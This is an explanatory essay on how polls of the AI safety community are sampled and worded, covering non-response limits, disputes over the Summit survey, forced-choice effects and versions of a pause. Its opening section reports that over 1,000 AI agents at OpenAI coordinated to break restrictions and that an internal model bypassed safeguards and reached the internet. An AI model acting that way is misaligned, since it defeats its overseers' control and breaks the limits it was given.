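# Polling the AI safety community on policy: what its members support and whether their views form camps

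## Who is polled about AI policy, and which policies they are asked about

Polls of the AI safety community ask people who work on or worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence what governments and companies should do about those dangers. Researchers, forum users and event organisers have run such polls since 2023. Some ask which safety practices AI companies should adopt, some whether development should slow down or stop, and others which neglected problems should be funded next. The samples are small and not representative, but the main alternative is to infer the community's views from its most vocal members.

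By late 2026 the policies in these polls were under active consideration. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the public learned in July that more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions. In September OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November its rival Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January, after months of calls from researchers and executives for slower development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

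### The AI safety community

The AI safety community has no membership list, so any definition of it is a convention. A workable definition includes everyone who works on, funds or regularly discusses reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

The AI safety community includes people with rather different jobs. Some work at AI companies, where they test models for dangerous abilities or train them to behave well. Others, at nonprofits, at universities or on their own, do alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governance researchers study laws, standards and treaties, funders pay for much of this work, and campaigners lobby and protest. The community also includes people who have no job in the field but argue about it on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to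 do the most good with limited money and time.

The paid part of the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy, with about 500 full-time equivalents, growing by roughly 30% a year. A count by employer misses forum regulars and engineers who split their time between safety and ordinary product work. The closest thing to a directory is AI Watch, a website where Rice tracks people and organisations in these communities. Rice describes a listing as mostly a "sociological indication" that someone is associated with the field, not a judgement on whether their work makes AI safer.

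The AI safety community has no membership register, so a poll's percentages can depend on whom the pollster counts as a member. In 2026 CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, compared the views of forum users with those of a panel of 14 researchers. A reader, Howie Lempel, objected that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and another on astronomical suffering. He thought hardly anyone would say that close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on such things. CaML agreed that this was a fair point but still saw value in a panel that had thought hard about these topics.

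Machine-learning researchers as a whole are a far larger group than the AI safety community, and many of them have never worked on catastrophic risk, so a poll of one group cannot substitute for a poll of the other. Most people who work on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions or intrusive surveillance, are also outside the safety community, and the two groups have argued over whose concerns deserve attention.

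People outside the AI safety community can still arrive at the same policies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His argument starts from commercial incentives, as he thinks a few unconstrained companies racing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Someone who fears human extinction could support the same policies. Support for a policy therefore doesn't show that a person belongs to the community, so a poll has to establish membership separately.

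### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though each poll words the definition a little differently. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a poll of 51 experts for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, defined AGI as systems that "achieve or exceed human performance" across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition without matching people on most cognitive tasks. One reader of CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026) complained that, depending on the definition, he could see the "post-AGI" world in its questions as already here or as never arriving.

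Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. That is well beyond AGI, but a legal definition of superintelligence can include AGI too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026), a summary of the bill that the senator and the representative announced in September, applies the term to any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That is almost GovAI's description of AGI. Their press release uses a narrower description, systems that surpass human intelligence. A respondent who selects "ban superintelligence" while thinking of a vastly superhuman system has therefore not necessarily endorsed this bill, which might forbid much more.

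Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It includes futures in which everybody survives but people lose control of events for good. Members of the community disagree about how bad some of those futures would be. Lotz relays a colleague's reporting that some Anthropic employees now believe humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the reporting and has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) takes human control as its starting point. Two respondents who both put existential risk at 20% may therefore fear different outcomes.

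### The range of policies, from acceleration to a ban

The most permissive policy is acceleration, in which government actively removes obstacles to faster AI development. Its supporters point to medical and scientific gains and to the rivalry with China. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to limit state-level AI rules, citing national and economic security (Gizmodo, 2026).

A milder position is to have no special rules for AI, so that ordinary law applies and the government otherwise waits. Amodei disagrees with this position, but he describes its appeal fairly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). To policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time, AI resembled the latest consumer app. Nobody knew what form its larger effects would take, so good rules were hard to design even for those who wanted them.

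Under voluntary commitments, companies promise to test their models or hold them back, though no law requires it. The rationale is that companies will imitate each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own hiring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the mechanism attractive but thinks its harm outweighs its benefit, because a company that races towards superintelligence to set an example also induces others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate.

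Sanders's office listed pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay if their safeguards fell behind, and complained on 3 September that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these. OpenAI did pause later that month. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it attributed the pause to safety and security work, spoke of a "real competitive cost", and did not know whether rival labs held themselves to comparable standards.

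Binding standards with audits would remove that handicap: every company has to meet the same requirements, and outsiders check. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are a detailed example. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent safety tests, with government authority to block a model;
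- outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further.

The last two go beyond auditing by limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for such a limit so that risk prevention can keep up. OpenAI has proposed a related cap on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which would rise as confidence in safety measures grows. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as one possible metric alongside other tests.

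Critics within the safety field object to both parts of Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticize the audits, arguing that if scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, a licensing system may simply approve dangerous work. This second objection seems more serious to me, because a legislature can lengthen the waiting periods but cannot create the science needed to predict a model's danger.

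The next step up is a pause triggered by an event. GovAI's survey included the statement that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". This policy is attractive because nobody gives up the benefits of AI until there is evidence of danger. But it depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, so Westover and Sheffield's doubts apply here too.

An immediate global pause would not depend on a trigger. The best-known call for one is the 2023 open letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes at length in a draft bill on data centres. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The pause had to be verifiable and include all the key actors, since a company that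 stopped alone would let the others take the lead. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The most restrictive policy is a ban on superintelligence, either with no end date or until stated conditions are met. Supporters argue that nobody should build a system that humanity may be unable to control, because there might be no second attempt. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among those who have called for a ban that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

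A respondent can support several of these policies at once, so their order here is only for convenience. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban, a pause on other advanced AI development, and a new federal agency to write binding rules. The pause would end once those rules were complete. Amodei wants binding rules and a slower pace but rejects a pause, and his own company has voluntarily delayed a training run. A poll that allowed only one answer per person would miss most of his views.

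### Why anyone polls this group

The plainest motive for GovAI's survey was that policymakers ask what experts think. Schuett and colleagues published it in June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified on the risks of AI at a US Senate hearing. No best practices yet existed for companies trying to build AGI, and the survey's stated aim was to help identify them. Companies could compare their own conduct with the findings to look for gaps. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and Britain could use the findings to set priorities, and standard-setting bodies could draw on them for their own documents.

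Funders and research groups have a more practical interest: they want to know what everyone else is neglecting. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) explain in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* that CaML needed to form views on contested questions to plan its work, and several second-round questions asked where the next dollar is best spent. CaML has a cause to advance, and its choice of topics reflects that, with a good deal about animals and digital minds. Such a poll can also only show a funder what respondents believe is neglected, and checking whether they are right requires data on budgets and head-counts.

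Members of the community also misjudge one another. CaML wrote on LessWrong that the people it talked to often had "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions", and it hoped the polls would show everyone where they were out of step. CaML based this on conversations and did not measure it, but people who disagree that widely about where the majority lies cannot all be right. A researcher who wrongly thinks a view is unpopular may keep quiet about it, and a campaigner may claim a consensus that doesn't exist. AE Studio had a similar interest when it surveyed about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists to compare views within and between the two groups.

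Polls of the general public cannot measure the AI safety community's views, but they reveal a weakness in polls of the community. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 US adults, in which most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it completely. The pollsters could weight the answers by age, gender, race and education because the census records how many Americans are in each group. Nobody has taken a census of the AI safety community, so pollsters cannot correct an unrepresentative sample of it in the same way.

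Three questions about these polls remain: what the respondents support once we allow for the wording, how far we can trust the figures given who chose to answer, and whether the views form lasting camps. A camp here means a group whose members hold together from year to year, recognise one another as a side and act alike. We can infer little about how people who work in the field divide, or whether they divide at all, from the arguments of late 2026. Those arguments, with Amodei for a slower pace and others for an outright ban, sound like a contest between camps, but several of the loudest participants are chief executives and members of Congress.

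## Choosing whom to ask, and who fails to answer

To draw a random sample, a pollster needs a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone who could be selected. The AI safety community has no membership list, so pollsters have instead surveyed experts they picked themselves, people who have published papers, guests at an event, or visitors to a forum. Each of these groups leaves out different people, so two honest polls can get different results even if nobody has changed their mind.

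Some people who get the chance to answer a poll don't. If their views differ from those of the people who do, the result has non-response bias, and collecting more answers from the same sort of people doesn't remove it.

### Four substitutes for a membership list

GovAI picked its experts by hand, as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes. The team first chose sectors: AGI labs (their term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), academia, civil society, and others, including government and consulting firms. They then chose organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation, and finally added people from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and job roles, but also considered who would be available and willing. They invited 92 people in the spring of 2023,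 and 51 answered.

This is a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers chose people for their expertise rather than at random. The method suits a field this small because 92 invitations can reach a large share of the leading specialists, but who counts as leading depends partly on whom the researchers know. Schuett and colleagues admit that their list was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team", and they suggest that later surveys include more junior and less well-known people. Of the 33 respondents who let them print their names, two worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and one at GovAI itself.

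Publications are also an imperfect guide to who has opinions worth collecting. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with experts, starts from the observation that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". An interviewer can ask why someone holds a view, and GovAI's rating scale did not record those reasons, but 17 interviews are too few to show how common a view is.

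A mass email avoids most of the hand-picking. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 people he knew through LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from that fellowship, which also funded the survey and of which he was a fellow at the time.

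A survey of conference authors will miss much of the AI safety community. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Only 9.3% of Field's respondents were safety researchers. His published job shares (66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1%) cannot come from 111 people but fit 86 exactly, which would mean eight safety researchers. His average ratings for that group are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Field set out to survey AI experts in general, so the small safety group is not a flaw in his survey, but it would be a mistake to quote those averages as the opinion of AI safety researchers.

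Event organisers find respondents more easily because their guests are already paying attention. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication. The guest list was the sampling frame, so the results depend partly on who the organisers thought mattered enough to invite.

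An open forum poll is the easiest method because it requires no invitations. One such poll in 2025 drew 39 votes. For a random sample of that size from a large population, the usual margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Even that is too optimistic here, because the voters were regular readers who noticed the post and cared enough about the question to click.

### How far non-respondents could change a result

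A pollster who knows how many people received an invitation can calculate limits on the error from non-response. Suppose *n* people are invited, *r* of them answer, and *a* of those agree with a statement. The share of all invited people who agree must lie between *a*/*n*, if every non-respondent disagrees, and (*a* + *n* − *r*)/*n*, if every non-respondent agrees.

On several of GovAI's statements, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed. Another 41 people were invited but did not respond. Agreement among all 92 would have been 54% if all 41 had disagreed and 99% if they had all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, and if half of the non-respondents had agreed, the figure would have been about 77%. Non-response might have made agreement look more widespread than it was, but even in the worst case a majority of the invited experts agreed.

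The distance between the two limits equals the share of people who did not answer, which is 45 percentage points for GovAI and 90 for Field. Even if all 111 of Field's respondents had agreed on something, agreement among the 1,090 could have been anywhere from 10% to 100%. Field notes that the response rate is also uncertain, because some respondents may have learned of the survey other than by email. To get a usable percentage for the whole group, we have to assume that the people who did not answer think like those who did.

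Field himself doubts this, because people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. He splits his results by occupation to reduce the problem. This helps if safety researchers answered more readily than engineers, but if worried engineers answered more readily than unworried ones, the engineers' average level of concern would still be too high. Some sceptics did respond, since 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

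People who start a survey can also skip questions or give up. GovAI made 20 of its 50 statements optional. Its respondents gave 2,285 ratings, so if all 51 rated the 30 compulsory statements, each optional one received about 38 ratings on average. Even if all 38 people agreed, they would not be a majority of the 92 experts invited, which would take 47. The results on the optional statements are therefore weaker evidence than those on the compulsory ones, though the percentages look equally precise. In Field's survey, 87 of the 111 respondents continued past a short reading passage, mostly on AI risk, to the final third of the survey. His comparison of opinions before and after the passage leaves out everyone who quit, who may include people the passage annoyed.

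Following up raises the response rate. Schuett and colleagues sent a reminder, invited the same experts to an online workshop where they mentioned the survey again, and wrote once more in the last three days, partly because spam filters might have caught the earlier emails. Reminders also provide a rough test of whether people who never reply hold different views. If those who replied only after a reminder answered differently from those who replied at once, the people who never replied probably differ further in the same direction.

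This arithmetic applies only to people on the list. GovAI's 54% is a lower limit for the 92 experts its researchers chose, and the AI safety community is much larger.

### How the mix of respondents changes a result

A poll can mislead even if everyone invited answers, because the result depends on how many respondents come from each part of the community. The forum post *aog's Shortform* describes two influential "scenes" in AI risk. One includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), LessWrong and the campaign groups Pause AI and Control AI. Its members tend to think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Anthropic, the research groups Redwood and METR, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. This second scene concentrates on practical technical methods for making AI safe.

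Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of one group supports a pause and 20% of the other does. If the supportive group makes up a fifth of respondents, a poll would find 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% in favour. With equal numbers from each group, it would find 55%. A journalist would report that the community opposes a pause in the first case and supports one in the second, although each group's views are the same in both polls.

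With these numbers, total support in per cent is 20 + 70*w*, where *w* is the supportive group's share of the sample, from 0 to 1. Support rises by seven points for every ten points added to that share, and passes 50% when the share is about 43%. Nobody knows the group's true share of the AI safety community, so pollsters can't weight the sample to match it. A pollster can instead ask respondents which part of the community they belong to and publish each group's answers separately, so that readers can see how the total changes under their own assumptions.

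Rob Bensinger of MIRI faced a version of this problem when he asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely a catastrophe was. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader wondered why his figures were higher than those from surveys of somewhat similar groups. The reader thought that people with high estimates might be over-represented, or that something about the survey might have encouraged high estimates. Bensinger had already suggested two ways the survey could have done so. Some respondents had been following a forum discussion that might have anchored their answers, and they knew that he considered the risk high. We can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

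### The dispute over the Summit survey

The Summit's organisers described their respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected on the EA Forum that the attendees were "heavily selected for belief alignment" with one set of views. He associated those views with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation and the Trajan House office building in Oxford. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

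Kulveit also complained about the attendees' reading list. The organisers had prioritised several widely read memos in which prominent members of the community argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, where people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents then favoured more effort on that risk more clearly than anything else. Kulveit called this an echo chamber, in which the organisers invite people who already lean towards a set of ideas, have them read essays by some of its most central figures, poll them, and present the outcome as agreement among the field's leaders. He thought such a survey had some use but mostly amplified existing voices.

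Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, agreed that the point about selection was fair for an event focused on existential risk. He also confirmed that some talks and some of the most popular memos stressed AI-enabled takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But he thought the effect was smaller than Kulveit implied. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners did very well, while some of the organisers' own choices received fewer votes. He had run the survey partly because he had heard people disagree about how the community spends its resources, so many respondents would already have thought about these questions. He believed that many had probably answered before they engaged with the memos or saw the full agenda, though he didn't have the full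 data.

I think the votes are weaker evidence than Rodriguez's reply suggests. They show that attendees liked the argument, but people selected for a sympathetic outlook would like it too. The timing of the survey responses matters more, and the organisers may be able to check it, because survey software normally records it. If those who responded before the memos went out favoured work on takeover as strongly as those who responded later, the memos did not produce the result. Selection would still be a problem, but only for generalising from the attendees to the wider community.

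Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, thought that Rodriguez had misread the objection about selection. The trouble was not that everyone at the Summit cared about existential risk, but that several groups who also care about it think differently from the one Kulveit described. Ngo named five:

- the circle around MIRI;
- the circle around Pause AI;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
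- a loosely defined group concerned with society, politics and the interaction of many agents, in which he placed both Kulveit and himself;
- people around Anthropic, who look more favourably on racing to build advanced AI, though he did not claim that they share a coherent worldview.

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups had been "decently" represented. Ngo had expected as much and was more worried that a gathering as large as the Summit averages the answers of each group's few real thought leaders with those of much less influential people. He argued that the result should therefore not be called the view of "AI safety leaders". He thought a better test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from the MIRI circle or Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. He did not know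 the guest list but expected a middling score.

Ngo's test is a good one for an organiser who wants to hear every important argument, but it would make the percentages harder to interpret. A sample of the strongest dissenters from each group would give a group of 20 people the same weight as one of 500 and over-represent dissent within both. An organiser has to decide whether to collect the range of views or to estimate how many people hold each one. The Summit survey tried to do some of both with a single guest list.

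Another reader pointed out that selection also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. People who expect it to be far off have less reason to make AI safety their career, so they are less likely to become leaders in the field and receive an invitation.

### Company employees and anonymity

Employees of AI companies have a particular reason to be careful, because an opinion about what AI companies should do is an opinion about their employer. Some do speak openly. Ngo published his thoughts on the debate over pausing AI while he worked at OpenAI, noting that he worked there and that the views were his own. But a pollster can't assume that employees who speak openly think like their quieter colleagues.

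GovAI used separate questionnaires for respondents' opinions and for their names and affiliations, so that the two could not be connected. Its researchers also withheld all demographic data and reworded respondents' written suggestions before publishing them. No survey of company safety staff alone appears to have been published. GovAI's survey comes closest, since 25 of its 51 respondents worked at AGI labs, but GovAI chose those 25 individually rather than sampling from a staff list.

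The list of named respondents includes eleven people from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and none from OpenAI, so about half of the company respondents seem to have been cautious enough to keep their names off it. Readers cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI took part. They also cannot check the researchers' comparison of company staff with academics, because the data on respondents' sectors remain private.

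Bensinger instead published individual answers next to whatever affiliation each respondent chose to give. That lets readers compare organisations, but colleagues at a small institute may be able to guess who gave which answer. No respondent gave DeepMind as an affiliation. Anonymity can also make a survey less convincing, and one reader of the Summit survey put little credence in anonymous AI safety "experts". A reasonable compromise is to publish results by type of employer and merge any group so small that its members could be identified.

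### Duplicate and outside voters

In an open poll, the pollster also may not know who voted or how often. Someone with two accounts can vote twice, and a campaigner can share the link with supporters who have never used the forum. Those supporters can distort the result even if they answer honestly.

A few such votes can change the outcome of a small poll. In another invented example, 21 of 39 votes (54%) favour a pause. If four of those 21 came from duplicate accounts or outsiders, the legitimate result would be 17 of 35 (49%). The forum can restrict voting to accounts that existed before the poll was announced, which stops people from registering just to vote. It can also show whether established users voted differently from newcomers. Neither measure shows that a voter belongs to the AI safety community, since many long-standing forum users are there for other topics.

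### Reaching people through their acquaintances

Respondent-driven sampling was designed for populations that have no register, and epidemiologists have used it to study people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few members and give each a few single-use invitation codes to pass on to other members. Those recruits receive codes in turn, and the researchers record who recruited whom. They also ask each respondent how many members they know. Someone who knows 100 people in the field is roughly ten times as likely to be recruited as someone who knows ten, so the analysis gives the first person's answers about a tenth of the weight.

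No poll of the AI safety community appears to have used this method. It could reach people who don't publish, go to summits or read forums, and the single-use codes would make duplicate votes harder. But the weights are only right if people pass their codes to acquaintances roughly at random and the network is well connected. If aog is right about the two scenes, a chain started in one could stay there for many rounds, so the researchers would need to start chains in both. They would also record who knows whom, which might put off the company employees they most want to reach.

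### What a pollster should disclose

Readers can correct for some of these problems, or at least recognise them, if whoever runs the poll publishes:

- the population the poll is meant to describe, and who decided which people belong to it;
- the pollster's own ties to the people invited;
- the number of people who received an invitation, started, finished and answered each question;
- the dates of the poll, and anything the organisers gave respondents to read beforehand;
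- the number of respondents in each subgroup, where this would not identify anyone;
- any answers left out of the results, with the reason, and the measures taken against duplicate votes.

GovAI meets most of these standards, and its researchers also registered their analysis plan in advance and published their code and non-identifying data. The Summit's organisers disclosed that they left out people who did not consent to publication, and acknowledged that this adds to the bias from attendance. They did not say how many people they invited, how many attended or how many answered in total. Without those figures, nobody can calculate limits for the Summit survey like those that show GovAI's majority is safe.

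## Wording the questions so that the answers can be compared

Two polls of the same people can get different results because their questions differ. A pollster has to decide whether to ask people if they agree with a statement or to have them choose between options, which alternative to offer, how precisely to describe a policy, and how to handle people who are unsure. Some of these decisions have changed results by 20 points or more.

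Most of the evidence on how much wording can matter comes from polls of the American public and surveys of AI researchers in general. These have far more respondents than any poll of the AI safety community, but they can't show what the community thinks.

### Rating a statement or choosing between two

A Likert item is a statement that respondents rate on an ordered scale, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GovAI's survey used 50 of them. They are quick to answer and record how strongly people feel, but some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, perhaps from politeness or haste. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence.

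The Sentience Institute runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey among US adults. In 2023, 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the pollsters asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, though nobody can sincerely support and oppose the same regulation.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the bias, if we assume that comparable people answered both versions. Let *s* be the percentage who sincerely support the regulation, *o* the percentage who sincerely oppose it, *b* the percentage who agree with either version, and *u* the percentage who agree with neither. Then:

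- *s* + *b* = 71
- *o* + *b* = 37
- *s* + *o* + *b* + *u* = 100

So *b* = 8 + *u* and *s* = 63 − *u*. If everyone agreed with at least one version, 8% agreed with anything and sincere support was 63%. If 10% agreed with neither version, 18% agreed with anything and sincere support was 53%. Sincere supporters outnumber opponents by 34 points in both cases, so the bias makes the majority look larger but doesn't explain the lead.

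Nobody appears to have measured agreement bias in the AI safety community. Specialists with firm opinions are probably less prone to it than the public. But GovAI's statements all recommended precautions, so any agreement bias would have raised support for every one of them.

A pollster can counter the bias by reversing half of the statements, provided that the reversed statements are real opposites. In a poll of Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. These statements are not opposites, because someone who thinks that creating AI is permissible but not obligatory would reject both.

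A forced choice makes the respondent pick between stated alternatives, such as slowing AI development or leaving its pace alone. Nobody can agree with both, so agreement bias is no longer a problem. But a forced choice doesn't record how strong a preference is, and the result depends heavily on which alternatives the question offers.

### Which alternative the pollster offers

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters from online opt-in panels. AIPI, which does research and polling on advanced AI to inform policymakers, designed and ran the poll itself and reviewed the questions internally. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar results, but because the wording was the same, this tested the sample and not the questions.

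The poll included these forced choices:

| Options offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation, 14% not sure |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban, 13% not sure |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 20% not sure |
| No new local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% no data centres, 21% without rules, 22% not sure |
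| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% no data centres, 47% with guardrails, 15% not sure |

The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research proved them safe. "Guardrails" meant mandatory safety measures and security standards, including protections against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models would face no additional rules.

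Support for the ban was 63% against no regulation but 21% against guardrails. Both results can occur without anyone changing their mind, since someone who likes guardrails best, a ban next and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation but guardrails over the ban. Support for a ban therefore depends on the alternative offered. A pollster who asks respondents to rank all three options can work out the result of each pairing and also count first choices.

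AIPI writes that its central questions presented regulation along with the counterargument. Other questions in the poll do include objections, but the guardrails option in these pairings lists the dangers that guardrails would address and none of their drawbacks. It also assumes that companies know how to stop AI from evading human control, which many AI safety researchers would want to dispute before choosing an answer.

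The poll's eight questions on federal oversight, which AIPI presents as a test of framing, differed in policy as well as wording. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The two data-centre questions are a cleaner test because both worded the ban identically. Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails.

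In a June poll described in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), adults saw a list of AI policies and ticked every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. Only 39.9% ticked the most popular option, a tax and dividend. An unticked box could mean opposition, indifference or haste, so we can't compare that figure with the 71% who supported mandatory safety tests when AIPI asked about them alone.

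Forced choices can appear to reverse a group's opinion. Among Republicans in AIPI's poll, 49% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 33% opposed it. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. The samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but a voter could support shared standards as an addition to American policy and still prefer independence if only one is available.

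### Four versions of a pause

Suppose a poll contains the statement "AI companies should pause the development of more capable AI." It doesn't say which companies would stop, whether they would stop now or after some event, or what their competitors would do. Here are four more precise versions, in which "stop" means training no model more capable than the best one available today:

- "A leading AI company should stop for six months from today, even if its competitors carry on."
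- "If independent tests show that its newest model can evade human control, a leading AI company should stop for six months, even if its competitors carry on."
- "All leading AI companies worldwide should stop for six months from today, under an agreement that inspectors can verify."
- "If independent tests show that any company's newest model can evade human control, all leading AI companies worldwide should stop for six months, under an agreement that inspectors can verify."

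A researcher can consistently accept some versions of a pause and reject others. Suppose she thinks that safety research needs time to catch up, but that if one careful company stopped today, it would hand the lead to careless ones. She also believes that no company should go on training more capable models once it can't control the one it has, whatever its rivals do. She would reject an immediate pause by one company, but accept an immediate global pause and a triggered pause, whether by one company or by all. A colleague who thinks that current models are safe enough, and that a pause is useless unless everyone joins, would accept only the triggered global pause.

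Suppose that 100 respondents all share the first researcher's views. If half of them read the vague statement as a pause by one company and half as a global pause, the poll will show a 50–50 split even though their views are the same. Conversely, two people who both agree with the vague statement may want incompatible policies.

The four versions differ only in who stops and when, so a pollster can see which of these matters. Comparisons between existing questions are usually messier. In AIPI's poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, though only 21% chose the ban over guardrails. If the same voters answered both, at least 61% of the sample agreed with the statement and didn't choose the ban. There are several possible reasons:

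- "Smarter than humans" may be a much higher threshold than "more powerful than today's systems".
- A voter can think that companies should not do something without wanting to make it illegal.
- The guardrails option also promised to keep AI under human control.
- One question asked for agreement and the other for a choice.

We can't tell how much each reason contributed, because all of these things changed at once.

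Journalists can also change a question after the poll is over by merging its answers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier AI development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% favoured slowing in an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The two articles probably describe the same poll, in which case the higher figure includes people who want development to stop. A headline about "slowing or stopping" would be accurate, but it would hide the difference between slowing development and stopping it.

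### More resources, and from which budget

Some polls, including the Summit survey, ask which areas should get more resources "on the margin", meaning which should get a little extra money or effort if it were available. A respondent's answer depends on whether they imagine a growing budget or a fixed one, in which one area can grow only if another shrinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field spends $100 million a year: $60 million on technical research, $30 million on policy and $10 million on the welfare of AI systems. A respondent expects the total to reach $120 million next year and would like $66 million to go to technical research, $42 million to policy and $12 million to AI welfare. If a pollster asks whether each area should get more money, she will say yes three times. But technical research would fall from 60% to 55% of the total, policy would rise from 30% to 35%, and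 AI welfare would stay at 10%. If the question assumed a fixed budget and she wanted those same shares, she would answer "less" for technical research, "more" for policy and "the same" for AI welfare.

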